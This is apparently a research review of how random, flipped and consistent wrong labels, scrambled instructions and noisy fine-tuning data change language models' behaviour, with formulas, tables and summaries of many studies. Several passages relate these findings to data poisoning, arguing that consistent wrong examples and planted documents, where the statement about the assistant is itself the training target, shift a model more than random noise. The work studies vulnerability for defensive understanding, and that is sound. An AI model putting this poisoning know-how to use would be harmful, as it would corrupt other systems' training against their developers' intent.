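Random labels contain no rule to learn, while flipped labels contain one that contradicts what the labels normally mean. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, used flipped labels to test whether the examples or the labels' normal meanings influence a model more. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt, with 16 examples per class, and tested models from five families on six binary classification tasks. They left the answer key unchanged, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score low.

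Suppose a model normally gets a share $a$ of the answers right and reverses a share $q$ of its answers because of the examples. Its accuracy is then roughly

$$A = a(1-q) + (1-a)q.$$

With $a = 0.9$, a model that ignores the examples scores 90%, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that always reverses its answers scores 10%. A score well below 50% is evidence of learning, because the model has to tell the positive reviews from the negative ones and then systematically give the opposite label.

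The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with gold labels to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. By the formula above, it reversed about 84% of its answers. The accuracy of small models barely changed. The original GPT-3 models, even the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than about chance. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model could have been guessing or could have reversed about half of its answers.

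Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models more resistant to flipped labels. The original models' accuracy fell to as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Instruction tuning also made the models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the corresponding PaLM model by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens models' ability to learn new labels, but strengthens their reliance on labels' usual meanings even more.

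Further training can partly undo this resistance in instruction-tuned models. In symbol tuning, developers fine-tune a model on examples with arbitrary symbols in place of natural labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models tuned this way, with no flipped labels in the tuning data, followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, and on average at least as well as models with pretraining alone.

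Kossen and colleagues also tested flipped labels, but they counted the flipped answer as correct, so a high score means the model followed the examples. With the maximum number of examples, LLaMA-2-70B did almost as well with flipped labels as with gold ones on three two-way tasks. The gap was 2 points for film reviews, 1 for subjective language and 0 for hate speech. The 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of 34 points on film reviews.

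The researchers nevertheless conclude that examples in a prompt cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. The larger model was still less certain of its flipped answers, and its performance levelled off as they added examples. On a four-way news task, where they shifted each label by one place, it scored 51 points lower than with gold labels. The conclusion seems right for the model's confidence and for that task, but on the three two-way tasks the model's actual answers flipped almost completely.

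Saying in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped some models when there were few examples, but the advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew. When Kossen and colleagues switched from gold to flipped labels partway through a prompt, or the other way round, the models' predictions favoured the more recent labelling even after equal numbers of gold and flipped examples.

The trend with size also appears in another family of models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples, and found that flipped labels influenced the larger models more, in both the original and chat versions.

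### Label experiments on newer models

Some recent small models also follow flipped labels after only a few examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models against the true labels, with eight examples.

| Model | Film reviews, gold labels | Film reviews, flipped labels | Hate speech, gold labels | Hate speech, flipped labels |
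|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 75.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 78.1% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 75.1% | 43.1% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, based mainly on a measure called the semantic override rate, which was zero throughout the experiments. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

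The accuracies, however, suggest that the base Llama model followed the flipped labels. Its accuracy fell well below 50% on both tasks, even though the prompt also contained an ordinary instruction to classify the text. The instruction-tuned version followed the flipped labels less, which fits the results for Flan-PaLM. The Gemma models also followed them much less readily on film reviews, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

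How readily a model adopts flipped labels also depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested flipped labels on transformers and on newer designs that replace some or all of the transformer's attention mechanism. All of the models learned the flipped labels on tasks that can be answered from the text in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial sentiment than to adopt a persona, so examples apparently change some behaviours much more easily than others.

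Fine-tuning on flipped labels can work better than putting them in a prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a set of tasks. Prompting alone did very poorly, while fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples. This is probably in part because fine-tuning trains the model to produce the swapped answers.

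Even without flipping, labels can do great harm if they are all the same. Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and replicated the finding that random labels do little damage. Liu then gave all eight examples the same label. In one task, the models had to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fitted a dog or a cat. When every example was labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

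Qwen3-8B, the model with the best score on balanced labels, fell abruptly from 42% accuracy on dog descriptions when seven of the eight labels were "cat" to zero when all eight were. The weaker models are less informative, because one of them scored only 51% even with balanced labels.

In another test, Liu labelled the examples with five nonsense words. Four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. This agrees with the earlier finding that examples show a model which labels are possible. Random labels usually preserve that information because all the normal labels still appear. Eight examples with the same label suggest that the answer is always the same, so repeating it is a reasonable response.

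These models are small by current standards, and the experiments with the most examples (up to 140) used models from 2023. Camassa and Shiller's fixed-answer experiment included larger current models, but copying one answer is easier than learning a rule that connects inputs with labels. Judging by the trend with size, the largest current models would probably follow flipped labels readily, unless fine-tuning has made them less likely to, as it did with Flan-PaLM.

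### Familiar tasks and consistent labels

Whether a wrong label matters also depends on how closely its example resembles the question. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. It separated tasks the models recognized from those they didn't, and varied whether the prompt contained an example similar to the question.

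When a model recognized the task and none of the examples resembled the question, random labels made little difference. One example did much better than an instruction alone, and adding more helped only slightly. The original finding describes this situation best.

Accuracy did fall when the examples included the test question itself with a wrong label, although the models didn't always copy that label. Smaller models copied it more often than larger ones, which relied more on what they had learned in pretraining. This is compatible with the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, since flipping every label suggests a rule, while one wrong label among several correct ones looks like a mistake.

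Kossen and colleagues found something similar when they put copies of the test question among ten examples. The models did not reliably reproduce the label of a single copy, but when there were four copies with the same label, they gave that label every time, even when the label was flipped.

Zhao and colleagues found that when the models did not recognize a task, they copied the label of the most similar example, whether or not it was right. Larger models did this more because they were better at spotting the similarity. When no example was similar, the models tended to repeat the label of the first example in the prompt.

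These experiments suggest that random labels do little harm when a model can already do the task and the examples only have to show which task it is. This is a narrower claim than people often draw from the 2022 result. The harm grows as random labels accumulate, and there is little reason to expect it to stay small on unfamiliar tasks. When wrong labels are consistent, capable models often follow them, even if this reverses the labels' usual meaning. Someone who poisons training data to produce a particular behaviour would normally make the examples consistent, so the experiments with flipped labels are a better guide to that threat than those with random ones.

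## How prompts and training change a model: theory and measurements inside it

Researchers have modeled task recognition mathematically by treating the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. A similar calculation for training shows why random labels can do much more damage in training than in a prompt.

### Working out the task from a prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model infers its task by something like Bayes' rule, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it with evidence. The hypotheses here are "concepts", the patterns behind different kinds of document. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word during pretraining, a model has to infer from the earlier words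 which kind of document they come from.

The same skill helps with a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and Marie Curie was. The examples make the biography pattern more probable, which in turn makes "Polish" more probable. For a finite list of concepts,

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

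Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the most probable answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Each join between examples adds some misleading evidence, because a real biography would be unlikely to jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh this misleading evidence. Longer examples help, even if only their inputs are longer.

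The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in pretraining. To test the theory, the researchers trained small networks on an artificial dataset generated from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed when the prompt used a concept absent from their training data.

A post from the Stanford AI Lab treats all four features of the examples that Min and colleagues tested as evidence about the concept, and it treats an instruction as a direct observation of that concept.

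### Sixteen examples and two possible tasks

A small calculation shows how random and flipped labels could have such different effects. Suppose a model has to choose between the ordinary task of labelling film reviews and a flipped version, in which "positive" means negative. Before it reads any labels, it favours the ordinary task by 1000 to 1. Suppose also that it expects a share $\epsilon$ of labels to be mistakes, whichever task is in force. After $r$ right labels and $w$ wrong ones, the odds for the ordinary task are

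$$1000\times\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)^{r-w}.$$

Only the difference between the two counts matters. These are the odds after 16 examples:

| Labels in the prompt | Model expects 20% mistakes | Model expects 45% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 8 wrong | 1000 to 1 for the ordinary task | 1000 to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 4 right, 12 wrong | 66 to 1 for the flipped task | 200 to 1 for the ordinary task |
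| All 16 wrong | 4.3 million to 1 for the flipped task | 40 to 1 for the ordinary task |

Eight right and eight wrong labels cancel out. If all 16 are wrong and the model assigns each label a 20% chance of being a mistake, each one favours the flipped task by a factor of 4, and together they favour it by $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion. Five wrong labels would be enough to overturn the prior. If that chance is 45%, each wrong label favours the flipped task by a factor of only 1.22, and overturning the prior would take 35 wrong labels.

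A model that often misreads the reviews can't identify which labels are wrong, so flipped labels affect it much as they would a model that assigns a high probability to labeling mistakes. This may partly explain why Wei and colleagues found that small models hardly responded to flipped labels. A stronger prior for the ordinary task would have a similar effect, and instruction tuning may produce one.

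Random labels don't always split evenly between right and wrong. About one in ten sets of 16 has at least 11 wrong labels, which is enough to make the flipped task more probable than the original if the model assigns each label a 20% chance of being wrong.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the labels are random. One right and one wrong label together have a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under either task, but 0.25 if the labels are random. Eight such pairs are 36 times as probable if the labels are random, and 70 pairs are more than 10 trillion times as probable. A model that initially assigned random labels a very low probability could therefore still assign them a low probability after 16 examples, but a high one after 140. That would fit the finding of Kossen and colleagues that random labels do more harm in longer prompts.

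### How far real models fit the Bayesian account

Real models depart from this arithmetic in several ways. The order of the labels doesn't affect the formula, but it changed the accuracy of the transformers that Xie and colleagues trained by 10% to 40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that language models also violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that a Bayesian learner shouldn't expect its prediction to drift in a known direction as it sees more data of the kind it already predicts, because if it could foresee the drift, it should already have changed its prediction.

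The requirement that the task be familiar also looks too strict. The Stanford post mentions that GPT-3 learned an artificial task it is unlikely to have been trained on, in which sports map to animals and vegetables map to sports. The post suggests that a concept might have several parts, so a model could combine familiar parts in a new way. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any new task has some familiar parts. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers matched a Bayesian predictor even on types of function absent from their pretraining.

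In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that whether a small transformer recognizes a known source or learns a new one depends on the variety of its training data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the set had few chains, the model identified which chain had produced a new sequence and used that chain's transition probabilities, stored in its weights, to predict the next state. When the set had many, the model counted what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also worked for chains it had never seen.

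The model used different circuits (sets of connected components) for the two methods. It needs a shorter sequence to identify a known chain, but this method fails on new chains. When trained on an intermediate number of chains, the model first learned the general method and later lost it as it memorized the training set. The evidence a model can use from its prompt therefore depends on how varied its training data is and how long it trains.

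### Training on random labels

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on film reviews whose labels come from coin flips, and the labels are target text. The model starts out 90% sure of the right answer. Its loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ when the label is right and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ when it is wrong. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac12(0.11)+\tfrac12(2.30)\approx 1.20 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A model that answered 50-50 would have an expected loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore rewards the model for becoming less sure of what it knew.

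More generally, let $q$ be the share of right labels and $p$ the probability the model gives to the right answer. The expected loss is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the model's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is $p-q$, so training pushes $p$ towards $q$. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and $p$ is already 90%, the average update is zero. If half are wrong, $p$ moves towards 50%, and if all are wrong, $p$ moves towards 0.

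A model that sees the same reviews many times can also lower its loss by memorizing their labels. Its loss on those reviews can then fall well below 0.69, and the calculation no longer shows how much skill the model keeps on new reviews.

Eight right and eight wrong labels in the prompt left the odds unchanged, but training on the same mixture tends to weaken the skill itself for as long as the model is more confident than the labels justify. According to the Stanford post, random labels cripple ordinary supervised learning but remove only one source of evidence from a prompt.

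Examples with flipped labels seem to have more similar effects in prompts and training data, since enough of them can reverse the model's answers in either case. But a prompt makes the flipped task more probable among the tasks the model can already represent, while training can teach the model to represent a new task.

### The comparison with gradient descent

If in-context learning were itself a form of gradient descent, an experiment on a prompt would be close to a small training experiment. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this is possible in a simple case. Their model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as $Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. One step of gradient descent on $N$ examples, with squared error and step size $\eta$, changes the matrix by

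$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-Wx_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after one step is

$$\Delta W\,x_{\text{new}}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{new}}).$$

This adds up the known answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new input. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input, can compute the same sum. The proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that ordinary transformers use to normalize the weights.

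The researchers then trained small transformers on regression problems to see whether they would find this solution. A single trained layer behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent, and deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only part of in-context learning.

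In the equation for $\Delta W$, if random labels of +1 and −1 average out to zero, the remaining term pulls the model's existing predictions towards zero. One small step would lower the model's confidence without changing many answers. Kossen and colleagues saw something like this in real models, where confidence fell well before accuracy did. But a Bayesian model that gradually assigned more probability to the labels being random would show the same pattern, so we can't distinguish the two accounts from behaviour alone.

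Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the comparison to language models. If one leaves out softmax, the effect of the examples on an attention layer has the same form as a change to its weights:

$$(W_0+\Delta W_{\text{examples}})\,q,$$

where $q$ represents the current token and $W_0$ gives the result without examples. They called in-context learning "implicit finetuning" and looked for similarities in two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. For each of six datasets, they put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on the same examples.

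On average, putting examples in the prompt corrected over 85% of the models' mistakes that fine-tuning corrected. But the prompts worked much better overall, so they would have corrected most of the same mistakes even if the two methods worked quite differently. On one film-review dataset, for example, the smaller model got 92.7% of reviews right with examples in the prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning.

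Dai and colleagues also measured whether the prompt and the fine-tuning changed the attention outputs in the same direction. The average similarity was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with almost zero for random changes. Deutch, Magar and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 on this measure if they were large enough. With a corrected measure, untrained models scored slightly higher than trained ones, even though untrained models can't learn from examples in their prompts. On a separate measure of attention patterns, the trained model scored clearly higher on some datasets.

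Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on later layers. Modifying gradient descent to remove this dependence raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that showing a transformer can carry out gradient descent doesn't show that real language models do. The small transformers in the earlier work trained directly on sequences of examples from one family of tasks, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The theoretical construction also requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and those in LLaMA-7B are far less sparse.

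A further problem is that the order of examples in a prompt can change a model's answers a lot, but doesn't affect the result of gradient descent on a whole batch. Shen and colleagues found that answers from prompts were more sensitive to order than even the results of gradient descent that processes examples in sequence.

They also gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. These tokens overlapped more between two orderings of the same prompt than between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned models did poorly with so few examples. On news topics, their accuracy was 42% after training on eight examples and 69% after 512. Models fine-tuned with different settings often disagreed with each other too, which weakens the evidence that prompting and fine-tuning have different effects. Even so,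 these experiments don't justify treating a prompt as a small fine-tuning run.

### Function vectors from instructions and from examples

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the task representations that instructions and examples produce inside a model. It uses function vectors, which are lists of numbers that can make a model perform a task when added to its activations, the values it computes while processing text.

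Todd and colleagues had developed the method for examples. It concentrates on attention heads, the many small units that carry out attention in each layer. For a task such as naming a country's capital, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on similar prompts that don't convey the task, such as examples with shuffled answers.
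3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Choose the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for this task. The sum is the function vector.

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions, which required prompts that looked like instructions but gave no information about the task. They used random tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks, matched to the real instructions in length and probability. They then added each function vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. In the best models, the vectors from instructions raised average accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 simple tasks.

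The 20 heads chosen for instructions and the 20 chosen for examples overlapped little, with seven in common in Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion. Chance would give less than one, so the model does use some of the same heads for both kinds of prompt. The heads chosen for examples had stronger individual effects, which suggests that the model spreads its response to an instruction over more heads.

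Adding both vectors together worked better than adding either one alone, except in the 8-billion-parameter base model. Some of the gain came from adding more in total, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. The result therefore gives only modest support to the idea that instructions and examples contribute different information.

Shuffled answers did far more harm here than random labels did in Min and colleagues' work. The 8-billion-parameter base model got 82% right with ten correct examples and 20% when the examples' answers were shuffled. Many of these tasks, such as choosing the first word in a list, don't have a small set of labels that reveals the task, so the model needs inputs paired with their correct answers.

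### The effect of format

Function vectors also depend on how a prompt presents its task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations, including opposites and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. In Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a relation's vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to its vectors from multiple choice. Within a format, vectors for different relations could be very similar.

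The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, whatever the format. They added up these heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors. The top five heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the top five for function vectors in any of the four models.

They compared the effects of the two kinds of vector using prompts that mixed opposites with translations into French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned the French translation a higher probability than the intended opposite, "sweet", which got only 2%. The table shows which token gained most when they added a vector for opposites.

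| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector from the multiple-choice format mostly made the model start its answer with a bracket. Concept vectors gave more consistent results across formats, but their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors when the formats matched, and they had little effect on questions without examples. So some of the difference Davidson and colleagues found between instructions and examples may come from format, because their examples contained a series of questions and answers, while their instructions came before a single question.

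### From activations to weights

Measurements of activations show which parts of a finished model respond to a prompt, but not which weights would change if a developer trained the model on the same text. The gradient can adjust any trainable weight that affects the loss, including weights outside the attention heads. So the fact that instructions and few-shot examples use mostly different heads doesn't show that descriptions and demonstrations in training data change separate parts of a model.

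Davidson and colleagues got better evidence about a model's weights by comparing released versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of training. Function vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, and again after training on preferences between answers. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Vectors from several instruction-tuned models also worked well in their base versions, so the base models could already use these task representations, even though giving them instructions produced the representations less reliably.

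Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of prompting and training in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers with the invented labels "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two labels. The model received the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and reached similar accuracy on new pairs either way.

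However, the model made different mistakes with the two methods. With examples in the prompt, it leaned more towards a familiar rule, checking which of the two numbers was larger. After fine-tuning, activations in the middle layers formed two opposite clusters, one for each label, while prompting preserved more of the differences between individual inputs. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights reduced the clustering, but the activations still looked more like those from full fine-tuning than like those from prompting.

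This was one artificial task with labels that meant nothing to the model beforehand, but it shows that a prompt and a training run can produce similar accuracy through different internal changes. Researchers would have to train one copy of a model on descriptions and another on demonstrations, then compare the copies' activations on identical questions, to find out whether both kinds of data leave the same representation in the weights.

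## Training on altered instructions, altered labels and conflicting descriptions

Training experiments are closer to data poisoning than prompt experiments are. Several also find that bad instructions do little harm, but the answers in their training data stayed correct. Wrong answers usually do more damage, and how much depends on how many there are and how consistent the errors are.

### Stripped definitions and wrong worked examples

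In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) instruction-tuned a T5 with 770 million parameters on several hundred tasks and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. Each input contained a definition of the task, one or two worked examples and a question, and the model learned to produce the answer.

One experiment cut each task definition down to the list of permitted outputs. For a task that involves choosing which of two sentences would make a story incoherent, for example, the definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with open-ended answers, the experiment removed the definition altogether. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models with full definitions, whether they had 10 training instances per task or 800.

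In another experiment, they kept the definition but replaced the worked example with one that had the right form and the wrong answer. When they tested the models with correct examples, those trained on wrong examples did almost as well as normally trained models with up to 50 training instances per task, and slightly worse with 200 or more.

These close results are not very impressive, because the models trained on little data had gained hardly any skill at classification for a bad instruction to damage. Guessing at random among the permitted labels gets 42.6% of the classification questions right. The untuned T5 got only 12.8%, largely because just 27% of its answers were permitted labels. Training on one instance per task raised that share to 97% and accuracy to 43%, about the same as guessing. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%.

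In the experiment with stripped definitions, every input still included two correct worked examples, which may have conveyed the task well enough without a definition.

A wrong example in the test prompt did lower performance, whether a model had been trained with correct examples, wrong examples or none. Training with wrong examples therefore hadn't taught models to disregard examples. Performance dropped most on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the example shows what kind of relation to look for.

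Removing the definition only at test time can also lower scores. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on ordinary instructions, scored 44.4 on open-ended tasks with full definitions and 34.8 without them. When Kung and Peng trained the underlying LLaMA model on their tasks, scores differed by only 3 points between training and testing with definitions and training and testing without them.

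### Scrambled instructions in larger models

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) ran a similar experiment on Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They altered the instructions in about 123,000 training examples by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, but left the responses unchanged. They tested the models on both normal and altered instructions, which Webson and Pavlick had not done.

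Training on altered instructions did no clear harm. The largest Llama scored 78.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training with every instruction altered, and 78.1% after normal training. But MMLU isn't a sensitive test of instruction tuning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 74.3% on it before any tuning, after normal tuning and after tuning on altered instructions.

A test of truthful and informative answers is better evidence, because tuning changed the scores a lot. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 33.5% before tuning and 60.2% after normal tuning on one of the datasets. When Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction, it scored 61.3%. But shuffling keeps the vocabulary, and a reader can often guess what "French into sentence the translate" means. In the researchers' example answers, the model made mistakes when an alteration removed or replaced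 a key word.

Unreliable instructions might still teach a model to rely on instructions less. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reports this effect in small transformers trained on regression problems. Each description gave an estimate of the hidden rule, but in some training runs 10% of the descriptions were about the wrong problem. Networks from those runs gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 even when every description in the test was relevant. They got only 60% of the possible benefit, measured by the number of examples a description could replace. The language models trained on scrambled wording didn't show a comparable loss, perhaps because most of their instructions still pointed to the right task.

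### Why correct answers protect the model

In all of these experiments, the altered material was conditioning text and the target text was correct. Suppose $C$ is the part of the input that someone alters, $X$ is the rest of the input and $Y$ is the correct answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach with the whole input is the entropy $H(Y\mid X,C)$, which is the uncertainty left about the answer. If the alteration makes $C$ useless, the lowest reachable loss becomes $H(Y\mid X)$. The difference is

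$$H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C)=I(Y;C\mid X),$$

the information that $C$ adds about the answer once the model has $X$. If the question and the worked examples already reveal the task, this is close to zero. The model can then learn to answer from $X$, and the correct targets keep rewarding it for doing so.

In a planted document, the statement about the assistant is the training target, so the example contains no correct answer to counteract it. Similarly, if Kung and Peng had computed the loss on their wrong worked examples, the model would have learned to produce those wrong answers too. A developer can therefore learn very little about planted documents from their results, which apply more closely to a fine-tuning set with careless prompts and good responses.

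Wrong targets and bad conditioning text also have different effects in ordinary fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models with the loss computed only on the responses. Some runs reversed sentiment labels, and others added typos or grammatical errors to the reviews. This table shows accuracy on clean test data after training with 40% of the examples altered.

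| Model | Clean training data | Reversed labels | Typos in reviews | Bad grammar in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a typo leaves a review readable while a reversed label changes the whole answer. Errors in the conditioning text are harmless only if enough of the useful information survives. Replacing each review with an unrelated one would have broken the link between input and answer as thoroughly as wrong labels.

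The paper also cites earlier work on translation, in which corrupted reference translations did substantially more damage than corrupted source sentences.

### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the classic experiment with random targets in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. One network, a small version of the Inception design, learned the random labels of all its training pictures but got only 9.8% of new pictures right, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it got 85.8% of new pictures right.

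The networks needed only a little longer to fit random labels than true ones. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only part of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Min and colleagues saw the opposite with random labels in prompts, which typically lowered models' scores by only a few points. The image networks started from scratch, so their results are a better guide to early pretraining than to fine-tuning.

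Language models can also memorize a few wrong answers without losing the general skill. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong sums. By the end of training, a model reproduced nearly all of the wrong sums it had trained on and still got nearly all new additions right.

Early in training, the model gave the correct sum even for problems whose training label was wrong, and it memorized the wrong sums only later. When Du and colleagues read out intermediate predictions from its layers, they often found the correct sum at the second-to-last stage, before the last layer replaced it with the memorized one. The model had apparently kept its ability to add and learned the wrong sums as exceptions. A developer who tested it only on new additions would miss these errors.

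Models don't always learn in this order. In the arithmetic experiments in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models quickly memorized the whole training set, learning the wrong labels faster than the right ones, and generalized only much later. Du and colleagues tested only small shares of error (2%, 5% and 10%) and expect generalization to collapse eventually as the share rises.

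### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

By the earlier loss calculation, a model trained on a two-way task with 40% wrong labels should assign about 60% probability to the right answer and still choose it every time. The sentiment models did worse, especially Qwen2, which was not far above guessing. With limited data, some kinds of review will have mostly wrong labels by chance, and a model trained repeatedly on the same data can memorize individual mistakes.

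Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, distinguished random label errors from consistent ones. They fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model on 2,818 examples written by another language model. The fine-tuned model reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. With clean labels, it got 86.9% of the test items right.

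| Errors in the training labels | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 |
| 20%, consistent | −7.4 |

To create consistent errors, Khan and Misri always replaced an option with the same wrong one, the one clean models most often confused with it. This did more than twice the damage of random errors at the same rate. Part of the difference may come from the wrong options being plausible, but they didn't test this with consistent, implausible replacements. They also chose the replacements using the test items, which could exaggerate the harm, and each noisy result comes from a single run.

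In every noisy run, the model's average confidence was lower than its accuracy. This matches the loss calculation and resembles what Kossen and colleagues found with random labels in prompts. Consistency also matters in both prompts and training data.

The evidence from larger models is less reliable. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers correct. They report that performance recovers once about half of the answers are correct. But they write in the abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance, while in the results section they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant. The study also has no model fine-tuned on entirely correct data. Its "100% correct" point is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so some of the apparent harm could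 come from fine-tuning itself.

### Wrong answers with sound reasoning

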